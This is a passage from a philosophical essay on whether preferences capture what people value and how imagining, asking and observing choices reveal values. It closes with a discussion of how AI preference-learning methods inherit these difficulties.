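Gandjour's criticism is more worrying. Adler lets the observer take another person's preferences into account without treating them as decisive. If the observer always follows them, Gandjour argues, sympathy will rank that person's outcomes just as empathy would. If she sometimes overrides them, Adler needs a theory of when she may do so, and Gandjour thinks Adler doesn't have one.

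### Understanding without concern

Suppose the con man imagines his victim's position perfectly. If conditional reflection is true, he now wants not to be robbed in a situation where he is exactly like her, as strongly as she wants not to be robbed. He can have this preference and still take her savings, because he will never be in that situation. Hare would say that he can't sincerely judge that he *ought* to take them. But Hare also accepts that anyone can avoid his argument by declining to make moral judgements, as a con man presumably often does. Harsanyi's observer has a reason to look after the victim's interests because he might turn out to be her, but the con man lacks this reason because he knows he isn't her.

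Imagination is more useful to someone who already wants to be fair. A driver who has decided to treat the cyclist's convenience as equal to his own still has to find out how much the bicycle matters to her, and he may not guess that she has a bad knee. Hare's procedure is a good way to find out. But he had already decided to weigh her convenience equally, and he could have done so out of concern for her or because he thought fairness required it.

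Concern, at least of the kind Adler describes, doesn't determine how much weight to give another person's values either. Two nurses may understand a Jehovah's Witness equally well and care about her equally, yet disagree about how much her own values should count in deciding what is good for her.

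## Whether preferences contain everything a person values

Nurses may disagree about how much a patient's own values should count in deciding what is good for her. Preference theorists of welfare hold that her own ranking settles the matter, because a person's life goes better for her when she gets what she prefers. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, go further, holding that morality is essentially about welfare, and welfare about preferences. If they are right, anyone who knew everybody's preferences would have nothing more to learn about what people value, at least for moral purposes.

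### The case for preferences

Harsanyi, whose impartial observer averages everyone's utilities, defends this theory in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He starts from what he calls the principle of preference autonomy, which is that when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

Older utilitarians used criteria other than preferences. Hedonists thought people want only pleasure for themselves, but someone who gives a friend a present usually wants to please the friend. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought certain states of mind, such as those involved in friendship and enjoying art, were good in themselves. Harsanyi objects that many people want other things as well, and that it is hard to see how Moore could prove they shouldn't.

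Harsanyi's principle also guards against paternalism. A daughter may be sure that her father would be happier in a flat near her than in his damp farmhouse. If he understands the choice and prefers the farmhouse, the principle implies that the farmhouse is better for him, so she can't claim to be moving him for his own good.

Another advantage is that we can measure a person's preferences, at least roughly, from the gambles he accepts, although Harsanyi also needs extended preferences to compare one person's preferences with another's.

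The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preferences more broadly than tastes or selfish wishes. In his account, to prefer one option to another is to rank it higher in light of everything one considers relevant, including enjoyment, duty, loyalty and other people's welfare. The father may rank the flat higher for comfort and the farmhouse higher for its memories, but his preference is his overall ranking of the two, even if he reaches it on a whim or by mistake.

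A preference in Hausman's sense can take account of everything a person values. But much of what people value has little to do with themselves, so it becomes less plausible that getting what they prefer is always good for *them*.

### Acting against one's own welfare

The economist Amartya Sen pressed this point in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, Sen calls that sympathy. Sympathy in this sense is closer to affective empathy or personal distress than to concern. Sen calls it commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. He says commitment drives "a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

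For example, an accountant might report her employer for cheating pensioners, knowing that she will lose her job. She may also expect to feel relieved afterwards. Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that her action can still be a commitment, because commitment depends on a person's reason for acting, not on how she expects to feel. So we can't identify commitments just by looking for choices that leave people worse off. Sen thought we would also need introspection and discussion.

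Hausman can reply that Sen uses "preference" too narrowly. The accountant seems to have weighed her job against the pensioners' savings and preferred, all things considered, to report the fraud. But if people are always better off when they get what they prefer, then reporting the fraud was good for her, and nobody can knowingly sacrifice her own welfare by acting on her preferences. So a preference theorist has to choose between narrow preferences, which leave out commitments, and total preferences, which don't measure welfare.

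Sen thinks economists expect too much of a single ranking. He calls someone with just one ranking for her interests, principles and choices a "rational fool". He suggests adding rankings of rankings. A woman who likes lamb best may wish she preferred vegetables, and may order vegetables because of that wish. A preference theorist can count this wish as one more preference, but then has to explain how it combines with her liking for lamb. *Amartya Sen's commitments* points out that we don't yet have a good theory of how people combine principles, loyalties and self-interest when they decide.

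### Wanting things for strangers

Derek Parfit described a related problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a stranger on a train who seems to be dying, and you strongly want him to recover. Doctors cure him much later, but you never hear of him again. You got what you wanted, yet it is hard to believe that his recovery made your life go better.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, thinks it wouldn't help to require that you find out. You would be pleased to hear the news, but the cure still seems to be good for the stranger and not for you. Barrett's solution is to change the usual description of a desire. Philosophers commonly treat desire as a relation between three things: an agent *A*, an outcome *x* and a strength *s*. Barrett adds a target *t*, the person for whose sake *A* wants *x*:

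D(*A*, *x*, *s*) becomes D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*)

A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. The outcome he wants and the strength of his desire could be the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. Barrett proposes that something is good for a person only to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. You wanted the stranger to recover for his sake, so his recovery doesn't benefit you. The accountant acted for the pensioners' sake, so she did make a sacrifice. A mother who begs her son to wear a helmet "for me" wants him to be safe for her own sake as well as his, and his safety is plausibly good for her too.

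Barrett argues that we can't always explain for whose sake a person wants something by what else they want. The father who wants the prize for his own sake may just want to feel proud. But if a friend's child is in danger, you may want the child to be safe for the child's sake or for your friend's, without wanting it as a means to anything else.

This seems to be a good repair to the preference theory of welfare, but the repaired theory counts much less of what people value as part of their welfare. Justice for the pensioners mattered more to the accountant than her job did, yet it no longer counts as part of her welfare. The same is true of keeping God's law for a patient who refuses blood purely for God's sake. On Barrett's account, anyone who considered only people's welfare would miss some of the things people make their greatest sacrifices for.

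### How much help a preference deserves

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asks how we should compare what different people stand to gain or lose. He calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference makes the man's claim to our help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

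Harsanyi, by contrast, thinks society should give higher priority to desires for which people will take big risks. He mentions someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has shut him out of higher education. Most of us would agree he deserves help. But the man with the monument is also willing to give up a great deal. If we would help the would-be student first, even if both wanted help equally badly, we must think education is more important than monuments.

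A preference theorist can give practical reasons for putting food first. People need food no matter what else they want to do, and if we gave the most aid to those who would sacrifice the most, people would have a reason to exaggerate what they would sacrifice. These are good reasons for a general policy, but they don't apply if we know that this man is sincere and would swap any food we gave him for stone.

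Sen and Williams suggest a position between the two, on which something matters morally only if somebody wants it, but not in proportion to how much people want it. They point out the odd result that something could be extremely valuable as long as one person wanted it slightly, and then become worthless when she stopped.

They also give an example in which the stronger desire seems to deserve less weight. Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly to stop Ms B from reading it. What she reads is her business, so his wish about her reading shouldn't count for more than his wish about his own. Harsanyi deals with some such cases by excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation. He says that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This is reasonable,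 but it is a moral judgement that we couldn't work out from the preferences themselves.

Objective standards have problems too. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using one seem inconclusive and may be circular. Perhaps we call food urgent because it ranks high on our standard, and accept the standard because it ranks food high. De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* still concludes that we need a moral basis, independent of people's preferences, for comparing their well-being. But a majority with no interest in religion might sincerely rank all religious projects near the bottom of such a standard.

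That danger is smaller if we distinguish helping people from leaving them alone. The man may have only a weak claim to our money for his monument, but a strong claim against anyone knocking it down. Scanlon's example is only about claims to help, so it doesn't show that we may override what people value whenever we think it unimportant.

### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

The philosopher Jon Elster named his essay in Sen and Williams's collection after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He asks why we should judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. Sen and Williams add that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom.

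In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of southern India who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently didn't feel angry about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

A preference theorist can say that these women lacked information. Once they understood that their situation was unhealthy and could be different, they wanted it to change, so they would have preferred clean water earlier if they had known more. This fits Nussbaum's example quite well. But people can also adapt without being ignorant. A labourer may know that men earn more than she does for the same work, and have stopped minding because minding made her miserable. Telling her about men's wages again would not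 change her preferences.

Not all adaptation is a reason for suspicion, however. A runner who loses a leg may come to care about coaching, and it would be insulting to tell him that his new ambition doesn't count. He may never have decided to care about it, so his case may not be explained by Elster's distinction between people who deliberately reshape what they want and people whose wants change without their noticing. We are probably less worried about him because coaching is a good way to spend one's life, whereas drinking dirty water is bad for anyone. We don't get that judgement about what is good for people from their preferences.

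Critics of adapted preferences risk the paternalism that Harsanyi wanted to avoid. If we can discount a woman's contentment with her wages, we might also discount her attachment to her marriage or her religion. In Nussbaum's example, though, the women learned more about their situation and made the demands themselves, so nobody had to overrule them.

### When neither option is better

Everyone in the examples so far could rank their options. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends an argument that people sometimes can't, even when they know everything relevant about the options. Suppose Maya could become a lawyer or a cellist, and after much thought she doesn't prefer either career. The law firm then offers her another £500 a year.

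1. Maya prefers the law job with the extra £500 to the same job without it.
2. If the original law job and the cello had been exactly equal for her, even a small improvement to the law job would make her prefer it to the cello.
3. The £500 doesn't make her prefer law to the cello.
4. Therefore the two careers were not equal, although she preferred neither.

This is called the small-improvement argument, and it shows that no single scale can represent Maya's preferences. If law and the cello both score 70, law with the pay rise scores slightly more than 70, so she should prefer it to the cello. If their scores differ, she should have preferred one from the start.

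Maya may prefer one career without realising it. Chang answers with an example in which a hidden preference is harder to believe in, because you are presumably the best judge of how things taste to you. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. Some philosophers, including Broome, think "better" is vague in such cases. Chang thinks the options are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

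*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as a full account of human values, and suggests that we could represent such cases with more than one number. For example, suppose Maya gives each option one score for pay and another for how much she would love the work. She thinks pay should count for between 40% and 70% of the total, but she can't be more exact.

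| Option | Pay | Love of the work | Total if pay counts 40% | Total if pay counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| Law with £500 more | 8.1 | 3 | 5.04 | 6.57 |
| Cello | 4 | 9 | 7.00 | 5.50 |
| Law with an enormous pay rise | 14 | 3 | 7.40 | 10.70 |

Suppose she prefers one option to another only if its total is higher at every percentage in her range. She prefers law with the extra £500 to law without it. She has no preference between law and the cello, with or without the £500, because the cello is ahead at 40% and law is ahead at 70%. But an enormous pay rise would put law ahead at every percentage, so her values still give her some guidance.

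Economists sometimes argue that people with gaps like these can lose money for nothing. Maya might swap the better-paid law job for the cello, then the cello for the original law job, and end up £500 worse off. But she can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse.

Gaps in a person's preferences limit what we can learn from the preference theory. They don't refute it, and Hausman regards complete rankings as an idealisation. But if Maya's parents want to know which career would be better for her, they can't find the answer in her preferences, although she cares a great deal about both music and money.

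### Different ways of valuing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, knowing what someone prefers may not tell us *how* she values it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made this point in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that people value things in different ways, such as by using, respecting or loving them, and that each way involves its own feelings and standards for behavior.

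Suppose two sisters each own one of their grandmother's rings, and each turns down £500 for hers. One is waiting for a better price, while the other loved her grandmother and would feel disloyal if she sold it. They have the same preference between the ring and £500, but only the second would grieve if her ring were stolen and the insurer paid its full value.

The preference theorist can reply that the sisters differ in other preferences. The loving sister would rather have the ring back than the insurance money, while the other wouldn't mind which she got. Enough comparisons like this could perhaps distinguish any two people with different values. But nobody starts with a complete list of someone's preferences. We can guess what the sisters would want in a new situation because we know one sees her ring as an investment and the other as a keepsake.

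Anderson's view also makes sense of people who refuse to make certain comparisons. If someone asks how much money you would take to betray a friend, you may find the question insulting. If a higher offer would only insult you more, it would be misleading for an economist to say you have a very high price.

Still, a person who values things in different ways sometimes has to choose between those things. She may have to decide whether to visit a sick friend or finish urgent work for a client, and she can't avoid the choice by pointing out that she loves the friend and merely respects the client. Anderson's pluralism explains why a ranking leaves something out, but it doesn't show that we could do without rankings.

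### What people would prefer if they knew more

Preference theorists often answer objections by changing which preferences count. Harsanyi distinguishes the *manifest* preferences that people show in their behaviour from their *true* preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If a man takes a herbal remedy without knowing that it is damaging his liver, his true preference is to stop taking it. Harsanyi can still claim to be using the man's own standard, because the man wants to be healthy.

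In an essay in Fehige and Wessels's collection, Brandt, from whom Hare took a similar idea, lists several ways a preference can be defective. It may come from a temporary mood, a false belief, a teacher's suggestion, or a generalisation from an abnormal case. For example, a woman who was bitten by a vicious dog as a child may avoid all dogs. Brandt thinks we can rationally criticise this preference if vividly picturing what she knows about ordinary dogs would change it.

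This answers the objections about the remedy and the dogs well, but it doesn't answer every objection. Barrett points out that a fully informed person may still want a stranger to recover. Scanlon's man may know everything about monuments and malnutrition and still prefer to build a monument.

It is also unclear why vividly picturing the facts should always improve a preference. A surgeon who pictured every cut as vividly as she could might stop wanting to operate. We would probably say that she had become squeamish, not that she had discovered her true preference, and part of our reason would be that we think her work is worth doing.

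*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) describes several other objections to defining welfare by the preferences of an ideally informed person. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden think that notions such as "complete information" are themselves normative. The philosopher Don Loeb objects that a fully informed version of me might be so different from me that it is hard to see what his motives have to do with my good. Another philosopher, Alexander Sarch, notes that if full information includes the correct theory of welfare, we learn only that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew what was good for them.

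Fumagalli therefore prefers a more modest theory, on which the preferences that matter are those people are *able* to form with accurate information and careful judgement. They needn't know everything or be perfectly consistent, and how much they need to know can depend on the person and the choice. This avoids asking what a nearly omniscient stranger would want, but we still need to decide how much information is enough. Someone who turns down chemotherapy should know much more than someone who turns down an umbrella, because a mistake about chemotherapy could be fatal.

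Fumagalli could answer that the man himself thinks dying is worse, so the standard is still his. That is enough in most cases, but it is less helpful when we suspect that someone's standards are the problem, as with the labourer who has stopped minding her low wages. We need only know what the man already cares about to correct his mistaken belief about a remedy. But we seem to need some prior idea of what is worth wanting before we can decide whether poverty or a religious upbringing has distorted someone's preferences or taught her something.

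Hausman avoids part of this difficulty by treating preferences as *evidence* of what is good for people. If someone is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of how to do it, her preferences probably indicate what would benefit her. This explains why the daughter should usually trust her father about the farmhouse, why we shouldn't trust the man with the remedy, and why your wish for the stranger's recovery isn't evidence about your own welfare. But we can't use Hausman's account to work out what welfare is, since we need at least a rough idea of that before we can decide who is a good judge of it.

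Some philosophers instead ask what a fully informed version of a person would want *for* the person as she actually is. A woman lost in the mountains needs a map, though a fully informed version of her wouldn't want one for herself. This is an improvement, but it assumes the informed version would want things to go well for the lost woman. The informed version might find her former self dull or contemptible. Her advice seems to be a reliable guide to the lost woman's good only if she cares about the lost woman.

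### A person's good and care for her

Darwall explains welfare in terms of care. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he proposes that something is good for a person if anyone who cares about her should want it for her, for her own sake. On this view, recovery is good for a depressed man even if he doesn't want it, because anyone who cares about him should want it for him. Anyone who cared about the women in Nussbaum's example should also have wanted clean water for them, even before they wanted it themselves. But people who care about you have no reason to want the stranger on the train to recover for your sake.

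Darwall ties the concept of welfare to concern, but on his account a person's welfare doesn't depend on whether anyone is actually concerned for her. Things can still be good for an orphan whom nobody loves, because the theory is about what someone who cared for her should want for her. Darwall also doesn't tie everything valuable to concern for a particular person. Justice for the pensioners can matter even though it isn't good for the accountant.

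The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that the theory may be circular. If caring about someone just means wanting what is good for her, then Darwall explains "good for her" by care and care by "good for her". He replies that care is a psychological attitude we can recognise without a theory of welfare. This is plausible, since small children have no theory of welfare but can tell that their parents care about them.

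Barrett has to answer a similar objection, because he also relies on the idea of wanting something for someone's sake. He imagines a parent whose adult son leads a villainous life and is very well off. The parent wants the son to be a good person, for the son's sake, even if that would make him worse off. Barrett concludes that wanting something for someone's sake is different from wanting it because it would increase that person's welfare.

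If that is right, Barrett's theory isn't circular, but the example creates a new problem for Darwall. The parent cares about the son and, it seems, should want him to be good for his own sake. By Darwall's definition, being good is then good for the son. But Barrett's example assumes that it would make him worse off. Darwall could say that people who care should want only what increases welfare, but this would bring back the circularity. He could also deny that the son is as well off as he seems. This would fit Darwall's view that the best lives include activities in which people appreciate things of real worth. But it is a substantial claim about what makes a life good, and someone who thinks a contented villain can be well off will reject it.

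Darwall's definition also leaves open how far we should follow a person's own values when we decide what to want for her. He deals with part of this problem by distinguishing care, which is concern for a person's good, from respect, which means giving weight to what she values even if it isn't good for her. The daughter may therefore be right that her father would be better off in the flat, but still wrong to make him leave the farmhouse. Harsanyi's principle seems more convincing as a reason to respect the father's decision than as proof that the damp house is good for him.

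## How well imagining, asking and watching choices reveal values

A daughter has to know what her father values before she can respect it. If he won't leave his damp farmhouse, she may assume he stays for the memories when the real reason is that he dreads depending on her. To find out, she could try to imagine how he sees it, ask him, or look at the choices he has made over the years.

### Imagining and asking

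Most people expect that imagining another person's perspective helps them understand that person. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described some of the experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that participants who imagined the other person's perspective would understand that person better than participants who had no special instructions.

The first 24 experiments tested this on nearly 2,000 people. In 15, participants judged strangers by naming emotions from photographs of faces, postures or eyes, telling real smiles from fake ones, or trying to spot lies. In most of the others, they predicted what their partner or someone they had just met thought about things like films, jokes, art and household activities. Half the participants were told to adopt the other person's perspective, "as if you were that person", and to remember that it might differ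 from their own.

Across all the experiments, people who took the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate (d = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13, where d, like g, is a difference in standard deviations). The average perspective-taker did worse than about 59% of the people who had no instructions. Perspective-takers judging strangers took longer to answer and reported trying harder to see the other person's side, so lack of effort doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

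They also became less self-centred. In a false-belief test like the one about Maxi's chocolate, they were less likely to expect a girl to look for her violin where her sister had secretly moved it. But being less self-centred doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. A wife who assumes that her husband shares her taste in holidays will often be right, since couples tend to be alike. If she sets her own taste aside, she needs a better guide to his. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed they were the same as their own.

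The people without instructions were also trying to work out what someone thought or felt, so they were probably already considering that person's point of view. The experiments show that trying harder to imagine it adds little, not that thinking about other people's minds is useless. Eyal and colleagues suggest that greater accuracy requires new information, and imagination can only use what a person already knows. They accept that perspective-taking might remind people to use their knowledge, as when a politician stops to consider what voters want before proposing a policy.

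In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right (out of 20) | How many they thought they had right |
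|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 (two groups) | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three right. Those who could use any strategy got fewer than five, even though the couples had been together for ten years on average. Asking improved accuracy only for the statements the couples discussed. The comparison puts imagining at a slight disadvantage, because a partner's typical day may have nothing to do with most of the opinions. It is also unsurprising that people do better after hearing the answers, which Eyal and colleagues compare to students asking their teacher what to write in an exam. More interestingly, people who had asked were not significantly more confident than people who had only imagined.

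People may not bother to ask if they can't tell that asking helps. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), a set of three Dutch experiments, tested this with 160 pairs of friends and a similar list of 21 statements. Predictors who had to ask were wrong by 0.86 points on average, compared with 1.35 for those who had no chance to ask. Of the 80 who were free to ask, 24 asked about none of the statements and only ten asked about all of them. Telling people that asking was the best strategy did not significantly change this. People who were more confident beforehand asked less, although they were no more accurate. One participant began to ask a friend about working from home, then said she didn't want to know and would answer for him.

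Asking doesn't always help, though. In another of the Dutch experiments, participants predicted how happy a stranger would be with different ways of dividing money between them. The 12 who asked questions were no more accurate than the 34 who didn't. These groups are small, but the result is plausible because most people feel much the same about getting less money than someone else. Asking helps most where people differ, as they do about religion or where to grow old. Sabato, Gozlan and Eyal (2025), in *Adolescents’ Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents*, cite unpublished work in which asking also had an advantage among strangers and ideological opponents.

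People can also get new information in other ways. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guessed how someone felt about a series of pictures. They guessed much more accurately if they saw the pictures themselves than if they watched a video of the person's face, though they overestimated how well they could read faces. *Lifting the curse of knowing* reports that feedback on how others interpreted earlier messages also helps people predict how others will interpret a new one. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review by Epley and Eyal, concludes that perspective-taking by itself is likely to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

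However, nearly all these experiments measured opinions, preferences or passing feelings, which are easier to report than values. The father can easily say that he would rather stay in the farmhouse, but he may not know why, or may not want to tell his daughter that he is afraid of being a burden. Eyal and colleagues note that people's reports are less reliable when they explain their own mental processes or when some answers would be embarrassing. So there is good evidence that asking people reveals what they prefer, but much weaker evidence that it reveals their reasons.

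### Experiences that nobody can imagine in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason why imagining might fail however hard people try. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Someone who has never tasted durian can't work out the taste from a description. Some experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to become a parent can't imagine what it will be like to love the particular child she would have, and she may come to value things that hardly matter to her now. Paul concludes that she can't make the decision in the usual way, by imagining each future and asking how good it would be for her.

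Paul mainly discusses people's choices about their own lives, but the problem seems at least as serious when we imagine someone else's life. A sighted person who walks around blindfolded learns something about suddenly losing her sight, but very little about a lifetime of blindness. If Paul is right, people sometimes can't do what Hare requires, because they can't fully represent what it is like to be in another person's position.

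One reply, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops, is that we can treat this as ordinary uncertainty and learn from people who have had the experience. In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found some support for this. Participants predicted their own reactions to an event more accurately from another person's report of it than from details of the event, though they expected the details to be more useful. But these experiments used small events, such as a speed date, that are unlikely to change anyone's values.

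Paul's stronger argument is about experiences that change a person's values. Parents may report that they are glad they had children, but they are judging by the standards they have as parents. Someone who values her solitude now has to decide whether to judge by her present standards or her future ones, and she can't learn which from a survey of parents. This resembles the problem of adapting to deprivation, except that the change may well be for the better.

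Paul's argument is less of a problem if we only want to know what someone values. A nurse can learn from a Jehovah's Witness that the patient cares more about keeping her faith than about surviving, and which treatments she would accept, without knowing what it is like to share her beliefs.

### Whether accurate prediction is enough

Even if the nurse can learn everything she needs to know by asking, the patient may want more from her than accuracy. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, the philosopher Olivia Bailey argues that people want others to understand their emotions by empathising with them. When we take up someone's point of view and feel some of her emotion, we can see from the inside how it makes sense. Bailey calls this humane understanding and thinks people value it for its own sake. A doctor who has read that widowers are often angry may correctly predict a widower's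 anger without understanding it in this way.

The experiments on accuracy don't refute this defence of empathy, because it is separate from the claims that empathy makes people accurate or moves them to help. The closest evidence comes from Sabato and colleagues, who asked 150 Israeli adolescents to recall being upset and wanting a parent to understand exactly how they felt. When they had to choose one strategy, 43% wanted the parent to take their perspective, while 24% wanted the parent to ask. Only 12% of the parents said they mainly took their child's perspective.

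This may partly support Bailey's view, but the adolescents' reasons don't clearly do so. Those who chose perspective-taking rated accurate understanding as a reason at least as highly as showing care, so many may have shared the common belief that perspective-taking helps people understand others accurately. Sabato and colleagues also suggest that adolescents may want to be understood by their parents without having to talk.

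Adolescents felt better understood if they believed that their parent took their perspective or asked about their feelings, but what the parents said they did made no significant difference. Feeling understood goes with liking someone, but *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* similarly warns against assuming without evidence that being understood does too. Yet in a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people who received AI-written replies felt less heard if they were told that an AI had written them. This suggests that people care about really being understood as well as feeling understood, as Bailey's argument would lead us to expect.

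### What choices reveal

Economists often look at what people do instead of imagining or asking what they want. If the father could have either the farmhouse or a flat at the same price and takes the farmhouse, they say he has revealed a preference for it. People can be more honest in what they do than in what they say, and someone who pays for a thing has a reason to think about whether he wants it.

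A single choice is weak evidence, though, because people get distracted and make mistakes. Researchers therefore often use a model named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common of its kind in machine learning. It allows for mistakes but assumes that people make bad choices less often the worse they are. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility multiplied by a number β, which represents how reliably the person chooses what is best for him. With two options, A and B, this gives:

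P(A) = exp(β × U(A)) ÷ [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β gets larger, he becomes more and more certain to take the better option. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × U(A)) shows that only the difference in utility matters:

P(A) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B)))]

Suppose the father walks to the village on 73 mornings out of 100 and drives on the other 27. The model gives a probability of 73% whenever β multiplied by the difference in utility equals 1, and that can happen in very different ways:

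| | Difference in utility | β | Product | Chance of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, careless choices | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 73% |
| Weak preference, careful choices | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 73% |

Either he loves walking but often grabs the car keys without thinking, or he hardly cares whether he walks or drives but nearly always notices which he would slightly prefer that day. Watching him for another thousand mornings would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

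Other choices help a little. If he listens to the radio instead of watching television 88% of the time, the product for that choice is 2. His preference for the radio is then twice as strong as his preference for walking, as long as he is equally careful about both. But we still can't compare him with his neighbour. If the council wants to close the footpath and both men walk on 73% of mornings, one may lose sixteen times as much as the other. Assuming the same β for everyone would treat careless people as if they cared less about everything, which would give someone tired or distracted too little weight. Harsanyi's observer faced a similar problem of scale.

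The model also assumes that mistakes are random. A man who has been trying to stop smoking for years may still light a cigarette nine times out of ten when he has the chance. For any β above zero, the model implies that he prefers to smoke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many human errors are systematic in this way. For example, people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities.

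### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

We can't separate a person's wants from his mistakes by observing his behaviour alone, even if we try to estimate both together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all his biases and limitations. An observer sees only the actions.

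Suppose the father usually beats his granddaughter at chess but makes mistakes late in the game. All of these explanations predict exactly the same moves:

| What he wants | How he turns it into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Plans well, but gets tired towards the end |
| To lose | Does the opposite of what his wishes require, and gets tired towards the end |
| Nothing | Would make these moves whatever he wanted |
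| To make exactly these moves | Does whatever he most wants at each moment |

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine that tried to serve the person on this basis could go badly wrong. Whatever it did, some set of wants would fit the person's behaviour and make the machine's policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

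When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanation in which the player wants to lose is hardly longer than the sensible one, since it only reverses his wants and his planning. The last two need little more than a description of his moves. The sensible explanation has to specify separately what he wants and where he goes wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that made the sensible explanation the shortest.

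Anyone watching the game would still say that he wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" that didn't come from observing behaviour. One might be that hardly anybody works against all his own wishes, and another that regretting a choice is a sign that it was a mistake.

Asking doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. If the father says that he wants to win, a man who always acted against his wishes might say the same while wanting to lose. We reasonably ignore this possibility because we assume that people usually mean what they say. Imagining is perhaps most useful here. The experiments suggest that it tells us little about what makes a particular person different, but knowing how we would act ourselves may help us tell whether someone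 made a mistake or did what they wanted.

### Machines that learn preferences

These difficulties also affect AI systems that learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward function that would best explain someone's behaviour. Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a model to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose. Both methods commonly use the Boltzmann model or something like it.

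Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a single ranking leaves out commitments and hard choices, and also that human error is hard to model. A developer could program in a list of known human biases, but would miss any that psychologists haven't discovered. A machine could learn people's biases along with their preferences, but this runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. This seems sensible, but those people would still have to find out what one another cared about.

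Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that choices reflect addiction, impulse and social pressure as well as values. Someone's choice to put her career before her friends looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. They also argue that even a careful interviewer needs some idea of what values are before she starts, because there are endless pairs of options she could ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, she might ask whether he would tell a friend a painful truth, but she would only think of that question if she already knew what integrity was.

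In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried asking about values directly. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion for making choices that is not merely a means to something else. If someone is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation might be one of her values, but needing the restaurant to be open is not.

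Researchers had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a short description of what mattered to them in that situation. One participant might want the AI to help the girl make her own choice without pushing any agenda, while another might want it to help her find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that context, and the researchers combined these judgements into what they call a moral graph.

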